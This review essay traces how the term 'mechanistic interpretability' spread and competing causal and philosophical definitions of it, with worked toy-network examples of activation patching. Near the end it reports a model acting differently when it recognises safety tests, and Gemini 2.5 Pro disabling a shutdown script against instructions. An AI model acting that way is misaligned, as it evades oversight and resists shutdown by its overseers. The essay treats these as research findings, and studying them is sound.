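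In November 2026 Barez and colleagues wrote in their survey that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged under this term". Their own author list is an example, bringing together Saphra, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Mor Geva, who helped organise the Vienna workshop, along with people from companies, nonprofits and a dozen universities.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done most to popularise the phrase, described a change of direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of networks. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in their written reasoning.

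### Counting the papers

Two studies give yearly counts and describe their methods. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used a program to extract key phrases from each paper's title and, where available, the authors' keywords, then merged variants of the same term. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports an April 2025 search for "mechanistic interpretability" in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The table shows these counts alongside the workshop's submissions.

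| Year | Scopus publications | Papers at five AI conferences | Workshop submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3 | not given | no workshop |
| 2023 | 9 | 13 | no workshop |
| 2024 | 23 | 27 | 143 |
| 2025 | not given | 100 | 320 |
| 2026 | not given | not given | 801 |

The conference figures are the most useful because the total number of papers is known for each year. The five conferences accepted 12,121 papers in 2023 and 19,800 in 2025, an increase of 63 percent. The number of papers on mechanistic interpretability rose almost eightfold, and their share of the total rose from about one in 930 to one in 200. The phrase spread much faster than the conferences grew, but the topic was still small in 2025, when the label "large language models" alone accounted for about 1,296 papers.

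Both methods miss many papers. The conference count may leave out papers that use the phrase only in the abstract or main text. The Scopus search found fewer papers in 2023 and 2024 than the five conferences alone, so its coverage of this field is clearly incomplete. The Scopus results may also include a few papers that use the phrase in the chemists' sense.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this partly on a set of signs that a topic is about to surge, but of the 71 topics that showed those signs in 2022, only 19 had at least tripled by 2025.

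There seems to be no comparable yearly count of the phrase in the titles or abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. These figures also exclude the forum posts and chat groups where the phrase spread before 2023, so the low numbers for 2022 understate how many people were already using it.

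## Does a mechanistic explanation have to be causal?

Researchers who want "mechanistic interpretability" to have an exact meaning usually define it in terms of causes, though they disagree about how much of the causal path an explanation has to cover. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) follow the wider literature on causality and define a mechanism as a chain that leads from a cause to an effect. They find this definition useful but observe that work on mechanistic interpretability doesn't enforce it. A count of papers that use the term therefore doesn't show how many of them identified causes inside a network.

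Mueller and colleagues call one of their examples, the sparse autoencoder, a correlational method. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions, in the hope that people can interpret each one. It might find a direction that becomes active whenever a text is in French, but on its own this doesn't show whether the network uses the direction for anything.

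### A function from causes to effects

The narrow technical sense is the loosest of the causal definitions. Saphra and Wiegreffe base it on causal mechanisms. A causal mechanism is a function that turns the values of some variables (the causes) into the values of others (the effects) in a regular way. The network with two hidden units contains three such functions: h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and y = 3·h1 + 0·h2.

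A variable can appear in a function without being a cause, as h2 does here. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact test. Variable A directly influences variable B if, for at least one fixed setting of all the other variables, changing A changes B. By this test, h1 directly influences y and h2 doesn't.

Research qualifies under the narrow technical sense if it finds causal mechanisms, even if they cover only part of the path between input and output. Saphra and Wiegreffe exclude behavioural testing, in which researchers vary the input and record the output, because it doesn't examine anything in between. They also exclude work that only describes how a network's activations are arranged or which activations tend to accompany which inputs.

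Causal knowledge doesn't always require an intervention, however. The output weights of the two-unit network, 3 and 0, show that y depends on h1 and not on h2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues, best known for popularising the standard way of training networks, was arguably the first mechanistic interpretability study. Rumelhart and colleagues studied a network small enough that they could see what rules it had learned by inspecting every weight and activation, without intervening. In a large network the effects of many weights combine and sometimes cancel, so researchers usually have to intervene to find out which components matter.

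Saphra and Wiegreffe also point to psychologists' finding that people prefer explanations of an event that include the mechanism behind it. People mention only the causes closest to the outcome, since a full account would be unmanageable. Researchers who study neural networks can intervene at any point in the network, so their explanations aren't limited to the last few steps.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that anyone who has a network's weights already knows all the low-level causal facts about it. A list of every multiplication would be causal and complete, but nobody could learn from it how the network solves its task. A useful explanation therefore has to be simpler than the network and still be right about what causes what.

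### Checking a simple algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Researchers have also used it to study weather patterns and human brains. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues turn it into a three-step procedure. The researcher writes down a small causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, matches each variable in the model to a place in the network, then makes the same intervention in both and checks whether the outputs agree. This is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching.

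For the two-unit network, the small model could be "store x1 in a variable V, then output 3·V". The researcher matches V to h1, then picks a base input for both models to process and a source input to supply the replacement value. Suppose the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,0). In the small model, V changes from 0 to 1 and the output becomes 3. In the network, h1 changes from 0 to 1 and y becomes 3·1 + 0·1 = 3, which matches the small model's output.

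One agreement could be a coincidence, so the researcher repeats the test for every pair of inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call the share of pairs that agree the interchange intervention accuracy. In simplified notation,

accuracy = (1/n²) · Σ 1[H(b,s) = N(b,s)],

where n is the number of possible inputs and the sum runs over every base b and source s. H(b,s) is the small model's output on b after V takes its value from s. N(b,s) is the network's output on b after the matching unit takes its value from s. The bracketed term is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

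The two-unit network has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Only the first number in each input affects the outputs. In the table, b1 is that number for the base and s1 is that number for the source, and each row stands for four pairs.

| b1 | s1 | Small model, V from source | Network, h1 from source | Network, h2 from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
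| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the researcher matches V to h1, the outputs agree in all 16 pairs, so the accuracy is 1 and the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. When the researcher matches V to h2, the outputs agree only if b1 and s1 are equal, which is true of 8 of the 16 pairs, so the accuracy is 0.5. The idle unit h2 gets this score without influencing anything, so an accuracy score means little until it is compared with that of an irrelevant component.

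Geiger, Wu and colleagues use a slightly larger example to show that a network can give all the right answers and still not work as expected. Their network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2 and h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2, and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1. It is right on all four input combinations. A natural hypothesis is that h1 stores x1, h2 stores x2, and the network checks that both are 1.

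The hypothesis fails on the base (0,1) with h1 taken from the source (1,0). The small model then has a 1 in both places and outputs "true". The network has h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it outputs "false". The small model and the network disagree in 6 of the 32 tests (16 per unit), so the accuracy is 81.25 percent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues then applied one step of a training method that rewards a network for matching the small model under interventions. This raised the accuracy to 100 percent without changing the network's outputs on the four ordinary inputs.

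A causal hypothesis predicts what would happen if one part of the network changed while the others stayed the same, and here the prediction is wrong. That counts against the hypothesis even though no input ever gives this network h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.5 together, which means the mismatch doesn't reveal any mistake the network would make in use.

A trained network may follow a causal model only partly. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues studied two models that judge how one sentence relates to another, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The model built on BERT, a transformer, answered 88.5 percent of the hardest test questions correctly, and the other, which used an older design, answered 46.3 percent. The small causal model was a logical procedure that compared matching phrases and combined the results. Interchange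 interventions showed that the BERT model partly followed this procedure and the other model didn't.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats accuracy as a matter of degree, because perfect abstraction is unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks. It also allows a variable to be spread over many neurons. Its method rotates the activations into new directions and swaps values along only some of them.

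### A complete path from input to output

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a stricter definition that they associate with Mueller and Geiger and their colleagues. It requires a complete causal path from the model's input through its internal representations to its output, so an explanation of only one step no longer qualifies. In the two-unit network, the circuit from x1 through h1 to y meets this requirement.

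Mueller and colleagues put the idea less strictly. They write that the field's main challenge is to recover the algorithm behind a network's behaviour, and they equate an algorithm with "a complete causal graph explaining how a model will generalize". A study can work towards this goal without reaching it. They also count the search for circuits as a causal method, though few circuits come close to a complete graph.

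Whether an explanation is complete also depends on its level of detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that a common kind of patching experiment tests a causal model with only three variables in a chain: an input, an intermediate variable and an output. Such a chain is complete at its own level of detail, but each link may stand for billions of multiplications. The end-to-end requirement is therefore demanding only if it also specifies how detailed the steps must be.

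### Four conditions at once

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose the most demanding definition in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation is about the neural network itself, not the larger system around it. A language model only produces probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot also needs a rule for using these probabilities to choose a token, and may have access to search tools or other models. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading its written reasoning is therefore a system-level explanation, not a model-level one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the restriction to models is historical. Researchers could study the causal mechanisms of whole systems, but the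 field happened to form around methods for studying models.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. In a longer version of the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine someone explaining that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. In this explanation each event causes the next, but the explanation fails because there is no aether. They see a similar problem in one account of grokking, the sudden shift from memorising examples to learning a rule. That account relies on the "efficiency" of different circuits, which is a hypothesised measure, not a part of the network.

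A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace a continuous chain from cause to effect "without any unexplained gaps". This rules out correlations, such as ice cream sales being higher on days with more shark attacks, and explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. It also rules out explanations that only appeal to a general law. "The rod got longer because metals expand when heated" leaves out the mechanism, which is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, increasing the average distance between them and so lengthening the rod.

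A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), defines the last condition, falsifiability, as making predictions that researchers can test. The claim that h1 carries x1 to the output predicts that y will fall from 3 to 0 when h1 does. A claim that h2 contributes in a way no measurement could detect would predict nothing and fail the condition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say what a good explanation of this kind should achieve. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The network that answers "true" for two 1s illustrates the difference, since the natural hypothesis predicts every output but is wrong about the steps. As a successful example, they cite the grokking paper by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, which explains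 how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They note that other explanations in the field match less well layer by layer.

An explanation can satisfy the four conditions and still be false. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid mechanistic explanations of the same model. Their proposed mechanisms were incompatible, so at least one of the explanations must be wrong. Researchers can use the definition to decide what kind of explanation to look for, but they need further evidence to choose between two candidates.

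### Organised parts and activities

Philosophers of science were debating what a mechanism is long before anyone applied the word to neural networks. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published an influential account in 2000, which Rabiza summarises and applies to deep learning in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI). In this account, a mechanism consists of entities and activities. Entities are parts with properties such as location and structure, and activities are what those parts do to produce change. The entities and activities are organised so that together they produce some phenomenon, from particular starting conditions to a particular end point.

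In a heart, the entities include chambers, valves and muscles. Knowing that the heartbeat stops without a certain muscle is useful, but a mechanistic explanation also covers what the muscle does and how its contractions work with the valves. Rabiza describes an image classifier in the same terms. Its entities are neurons, filters and layers, and its activities include sliding the filters over the image and setting negative values to zero. The process starts with an image and ends with a probability for each class.

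This account requires more than a single patching experiment provides. Patching h1 shows that y depends on it, but not what h1 does or how it fits in with the other parts. But the philosophers always start from a chosen phenomenon, so they don't necessarily require a path through the entire network.

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) use these ideas to argue that AI researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They say most research on explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy that matches particular methods to particular needs. LIME, for example, builds a simple model that approximates a classifier's decision in a single case and shows which features of the input mattered most. This may be enough to choose between two classifiers, but it doesn't explain how either one works as a whole or predict what it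 will do in a new situation.

Their example of the drawback is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this. A map that highlighted the label would have shown that it mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

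Kästner and Crook recommend several strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition breaks a capacity into simpler functions, and localisation assigns each function to a part of the system. Recomposition puts the parts back together to check that the account works. Kästner and Crook find all three in the research on curve detectors by Olah's team. The team sorted neurons into families by what they respond to, traced the connections between them, and finally set the weights of a new circuit by hand. Kästner and Crook regard the handmade circuit as a severe test, meaning one that the team's account would probably have failed if it had been wrong.

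Kästner and Crook also say that mechanistic interpretability differs from other explainable AI in how researchers coordinate their methods, not in the methods themselves. A saliency map could therefore contribute to a mechanistic investigation. They also include representation engineering, which looks for high-level concepts inside a model, although its creators presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. In Kästner and Crook's view, the investigation as a whole must include causal experiments, but individual steps can be purely descriptive.

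Kästner and Crook answer several objections to the comparison with biology. Critics point out that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to inspect. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which may involve many parameters and often recur, and that software may automate some of the work. Critics also point out that neuroscientists still can't explain the brain after decades of effort. They reply that AI researchers know every weight of their networks and can perform any experiment on them with complete precision. If a network doesn't divide neatly into neurons or layers with separate functions, its working parts may be more spread out, and only research can settle how far a given network can be decomposed.

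These replies make the approach worth trying, but there is little evidence that it can explain a whole system. The curve detector circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, and the team's account of the network covers only its first five layers. Kästner and Crook want explanations that capture the entire functional structure of a trained model, but their case study doesn't provide one.

### Induction heads

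Induction heads are a standard example of a mechanistic explanation, but definitions of the term treat them differently. Suppose a language model reads "ABABA", where each letter stands for a token, and predicts "B". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, some attention heads search for an earlier occurrence of "A" and work with other heads that attend to the token after it. That token is "B", so the model predicts "B" again. If this is right, replacing these heads' output with their output on "ACACA" should shift the prediction towards "C".

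| Definition | Requirement | Do induction heads qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical sense | A causal mechanism for at least part of the path from input to output | Yes |
| End-to-end requirement | A complete causal path from input to output | No |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | A model-level, ontic and falsifiable explanation with no gaps in the causal chain | No, if taken literally |
| Machamer, Darden and Craver | Organised parts and activities responsible for a phenomenon | Yes, for a limited phenomenon |

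The explanation meets the narrow technical sense because it identifies internal components and describes what they contribute to the prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe use it as their example. It fails the end-to-end requirement because it covers only the middle of the path from input to output. A complete account would also explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the earlier tokens to predicting "B".

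Because of the same gaps, the explanation also fails to meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. It meets three of their four conditions, because it is about the model itself, attention heads are real parts of the model, and the prediction about "ACACA" could turn out to be false. It fails only the condition that requires an unbroken causal chain.

Under the philosophers' account, the heads are entities, searching and attending are activities, and the way the heads depend on one another is the organisation. Whether this is enough depends on what is being explained. The heads explain most of how the model finds the token that followed "A" last time, but only part of why it outputs "B".

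The end-to-end requirement is therefore too strict to describe what researchers mean by "mechanistic interpretability". Saphra and Wiegreffe note that it excludes most early work in the field and that few people have adopted it. A definition that leaves out induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, doesn't match how researchers use the term. Biologists who discover what one enzyme does are studying a mechanism, even though they haven't explained the whole cell. The requirement is still a reasonable standard for a finished explanation, because applying it shows what the usual account of induction heads leaves unexplained.

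### Objections to the strict definitions

If a mechanistic explanation can't leave anything out, there may be no mechanistic explanations. Rabiza discusses a strict view in the philosophy of mechanisms that requires an explanation to specify every relevant part and operation, including the physical ones. A neural network usually exists as a series of matrix calculations that could run on many kinds of hardware, so even a perfect account of its circuits would leave out the chips. In reply, Rabiza borrows the idea of a "mechanism sketch", an explanation that deliberately omits some structural details. The hardware rarely matters when explaining why a model made a particular decision, though it does if, for example, a chip is too slow for a self-driving car to recognise an image in time.

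Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a similar point about detail. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". A researcher who wants to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise explanation than one who wants to steer it roughly. This is sensible, but it weakens their own demand for a chain without gaps, because a chain that looks continuous at one scale will have gaps at a finer one.

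The ontic condition raises a different difficulty. Attention heads are plainly parts of a transformer, but researchers only infer features, and no direct test shows that features are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Physicists believe in electrons, which they can't see, because theories about electrons make accurate new predictions, and this would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. In the same way, if an explanation accurately predicts a network's activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that the network uses them, the features it refers to are probably real.

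The strength of the argument depends on the predictions. The two incompatible explanations of one model both seemed successful, so apparent success isn't enough to show that an explanation matches the steps inside a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to show this.

An explanation could also be causal, complete and true without helping anyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks use "alien concepts", which affect their behaviour but people could never understand. They conjecture the opposite, without arguing for it: that people can understand everything important about how such systems behave. They say that if this conjecture is badly wrong, the field's project will fail, however good its causal methods are.

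Finally, strict definitions exclude useful research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say theirs leaves out interpreting a model's written reasoning, describing models in terms of human concepts, and attributing beliefs or other attitudes to them. They say this isn't a criticism, since such work may be valuable in itself or help researchers find mechanisms. They only want to "refrain from calling daffodils tulips". But this distinction may be hard to maintain when the label attracts students and grants, because researchers whose work is excluded have a reason to resist it.

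A less rigid rule could apply the causal requirement to the finished explanation instead of to every paper. Training a sparse autoencoder could then be part of mechanistic research. Training finds directions that might be features, and researchers then intervene on those directions to see whether the output changes. Mueller and colleagues describe methods that intervene on components found "in potentially correlational ways", and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues include sparse autoencoders in their causal theory as one way of finding features. If every paper had to meet the requirement, a study that only trains an autoencoder and labels its directions wouldn't qualify.

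## How did the phrase come to cover almost any look inside a model?

Researchers rarely apply these causal definitions when they decide what a workshop should accept. The organisers of the 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop kept the demanding goal that Elhage and colleagues had set in 2021, defining the field as reverse engineering a network's algorithms "into human-understandable mechanisms". But they left the choice of method open, saying only that researchers "often" do this by examining weights and activations to find circuits.

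Their call for papers covered much more than the definition did. They invited studies of individual neurons, tests of existing techniques, software, tutorials, negative results, and anything else that authors could convincingly argue would advance the field. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, Nanda welcomed any work towards a principled understanding of model internals, "even if it's not 'traditional' mech interp".

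The organisers did treat some methods as outside the field. They asked whether mechanistic interpretability could win a "fair fight" against "strong non-mechanistic baselines", such as fine-tuning (training a model further) and representation engineering. They also listed probing among the baselines. But elsewhere in the call they credited "techniques from mechanistic interpretability" with controlling what models do, and cited a 2023 paper in which Turner and colleagues steered a model by adding a direction to its activations. Representation engineering does much the same thing, so the organisers counted essentially one operation both as mechanistic interpretability and as an alternative to it.

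The prizes also covered a broad range of work. Judging by their titles, two of the five winning or commended papers are about circuits or causes. One tests the hypothesis that circuits explain behaviour, and the other is about problems with counterfactuals. The other three are about what activations represent. They include the first-prize paper, on the geometry of concepts in language models, and the runner-up, on a method for reading information from activations. These three may also contain causal experiments that their titles don't mention.

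In 2025 the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop asked for papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", and promised "an expansive view" of what that could mean. The next edition broadened the definition of the field to match. ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026) defines it by methods for understanding a model's "internals–weights and activations", without mentioning reverse engineering. In their proposal for that edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno call it "the study of how neural networks function".

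Other organisers broadened their use of the term at different speeds. In 2024, NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series* invited submissions on "all aspects of interpretability", which is the broad cultural sense. A year later, ICML's *Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* still defined the field as reverse engineering a model's internal computations. The broad technical sense has therefore spread without replacing the original one.

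### How probes, autoencoders and gradients came in

Probes came under the phrase partly because researchers used them as baselines. To show that a mechanistic method beats a probe, researchers have to train a probe, and sometimes the probe does better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team reports that this "by and large seems to have been false", and it now advises researchers to try probes before anything more elaborate.

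Sparse autoencoders began as a tool for reverse engineering. Olah's team had struggled with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a toy model of this. It compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

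h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a grid of weights, Wᵀ is the same grid with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

Suppose the model has to store three features in two numbers. It can assign them three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and set b to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, then Wᵀh is (1, −0.5, −0.5), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, Wᵀh is (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features come out at half strength. The compression works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

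Neither of the two stored numbers corresponds to a single feature, so studying them one at a time would reveal little. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the three directions. Researchers could then work out how the recovered features connect, much as Olah's team had done with curve detectors.

Finding the directions became its own research subject. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on it, and judged progress mainly by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations using few directions at a time. They now consider this a mistake, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. They also think the errors are far too large for the work to count as reverse engineering, and describe autoencoders as "about representations not mechanisms". Much of the field's best-known work was at most a preliminary step by the standard of 2021.

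Gradients returned as a way to save computing time. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component a researcher wants to test. In 2023 Nanda described a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

estimated change in y = (source activation − base activation) × gradient of y with respect to that activation.

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. In the two-unit network, with base (0,0) and source (1,1), the estimate is (1 − 0) × 3 = 3 for h1 and (1 − 0) × 0 = 0 for h2. Both match the results of real patching.

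The estimate can fail when the network has a cut-off. Suppose the output is y = max(0, 3·h1 − 1). At h1 = 0 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of changing h1 to 1 is also 0, but making the change raises y from 0 to 2. Researchers therefore use the estimate to find promising components, then patch those to measure the real effect.

The calculation is similar to the one that produces saliency maps, which Olah meant to move away from with his phrase, but it scores hidden units instead of pixels. Unlike a saliency map, it can therefore distinguish the two-unit network from its swapped version.

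### Where two reviews draw the line

Bereska and Gavves draw a tight boundary. They divide interpretability into four approaches:

- Behavioural research studies only inputs and outputs.
- Attributional research traces a prediction back to parts of the input, usually with gradients.
- Concept-based research looks for high-level concepts in a model's representations, and includes both probing and representation engineering.
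- Mechanistic research starts from features, neurons and connections, and works up to a causal account of the computation.

Bereska and Gavves write that mechanistic interpretability stands out mainly for its ambition to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and for its strong motivation towards AI safety. The second criterion concerns the researcher's reasons, so taken strictly, it would exclude someone who reverse engineered an entire network out of curiosity. They probably mean it to describe typical work in the field, not to set a requirement. They also blur the boundary a little by discussing some kinds of probe in the same part of their methods chapter as sparse autoencoders.

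Sharkey and colleagues define the field as the study of how a model solves a general class of problems. They separate it from two other threads of interpretability research, which are building models that are interpretable by design and explaining why a model made a particular decision. They place gradient attribution in the second thread, so a saliency map that shows why a classifier labelled one scan as diseased is outside their field.

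Sharkey and colleagues leave motives out of their question, and they include probes and sparse autoencoders among the methods for answering it. They describe two strategies. Researchers can divide a network into parts and study what each part does, or they can choose a concept and look for the parts that represent it. Bereska and Gavves treat the second strategy as a separate approach, whereas Sharkey and colleagues count it as one of the field's two strategies.

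| Study | Bereska and Gavves | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads x2 from h2 | Outside: concept-based | Inside, as one of the methods |
| Saliency map for one photograph | Outside: attributional | Outside: explains one decision |
| 26 heads that pick the right name in GPT-2 small | Inside | Inside |
| Whole network reverse engineered out of curiosity | Meets the ambition but not the motive | Inside |

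The difference over probes matters most in practice, because probes are common and easy to train. But a probe alone doesn't answer Sharkey and colleagues' question. The probe on h2, for example, shows nothing about how the two-unit network computes its output. Their definition makes sense if probing is one step in a longer investigation, but it is too broad if every paper that trains a probe qualifies.

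### Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Bereska and Gavves treated ambition and concern for safety as parts of the same project. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, and argued that researchers who care about safety should mostly give up that ambition. The team's main priority is for AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, to turn out well, and it wants results within about ten years.

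The team proposes that researchers start from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help with safety, and then choose a proxy task, which they can measure on today's models to track progress towards that goal. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. It welcomes exploration driven by curiosity but recommends a time limit, after which researchers should check their insights on a proxy task or move on. The team aims for two weeks in its own work but says the ideal length varies.

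Their main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

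The DeepMind team points out a possible flaw in this experiment. If the direction also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but seeing the output change after an intervention isn't enough to show why it changed.

In another example, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

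The team would not call this mechanistic interpretability ("We would say no, it is not"), though they regard the question as unimportant. An appendix gives a definition they have found useful: research is "mechanistic" if it concerns a model's weights and activations, and "interpretability" if it tries to understand or explain behaviour. The two properties give four combinations.

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
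|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability, such as finding a circuit | "Model internals", such as steering Sonnet 4.5 |
| Doesn't use them | Black-box interpretability, such as reading written reasoning | Standard machine learning |

The team had previously worked on research that was both mechanistic and about interpretability, which is one of the table's four cells. It now works on anything that fits at least one of those descriptions, which covers every cell except standard machine learning.

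People who cite this post for a broad definition of mechanistic interpretability can easily confuse the scope of the team's work with its definition of the phrase. The team widened its work to three cells, but its definition still covers only one. That cell is much broader than the original meaning, and the team says it deliberately made the definition broader than "a focus on reverse-engineering". The definition even includes explanations of a single instance of behaviour, which Sharkey and colleagues assign to a different thread. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote both documents, which drew the boundary differently within a year of each other.

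Read literally, the definition arguably lets saliency maps back in, because computing a gradient requires the weights and the map is meant to explain behaviour. The team's table supports this reading, since it classifies research by whether it uses a model's internals. Someone could still exclude saliency maps as the broad technical sense does, on the grounds that a map of pixels isn't really about the weights.

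### Who objected

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the post that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from major discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before formulating them. He also worried that a project such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested could shift from making models safer to producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders.

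Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The two disagree mainly about what would reduce the risk. Ngo has little confidence in work that doesn't aim at something principled, and names mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good. Shah expects many limited improvements to add up to a substantial reduction in risk. The DeepMind team concedes part of Ngo's point, writing that its advice may sacrifice some breakthroughs and that some researchers should keep following their curiosity.

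Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after the DeepMind post. Gao writes that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, especially when competing hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the outside. The two-unit network and its swapped version are an extreme case, because they give the same output for every input and differ only internally. Gao also points to progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits, including recent OpenAI work on networks trained to have few connections.

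*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that under the programme researchers would keep using tools such as probes and autoencoders but judge them by a chosen score instead of by what they reveal. The DeepMind team anticipates part of this objection. It warns that researchers can overfit to a proxy task, and says that a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when the task is to predict what an intervention will do.

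Ngo thought the team was giving up too much, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought it should never have needed to change course. In a comment on the same post, Hendrycks praised Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and asked why the approach had dominated for so long.

The change had been under way for some time. The podcaster Rob Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with Nanda by writing that "the most ambitious vision of mech interp he once dreamed of is probably dead". By the end of the year, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research area and estimated that it had the equivalent of 30 to 60 people working on it full time.

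### "Ambitious mech interp" as the new name for the old meaning

The LessWrong post *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?* is for newcomers who read older texts on AI safety. It explains that "mech interp" used to mean reverse engineering a network's representations and mechanisms, and now means any technique that looks at a model's internals to understand, explain or predict its behaviour. According to the post, people now call the reverse engineering work "ambitious mech interp", and they used to call the broader group of methods "transparency techniques". The author considers the change reasonable.

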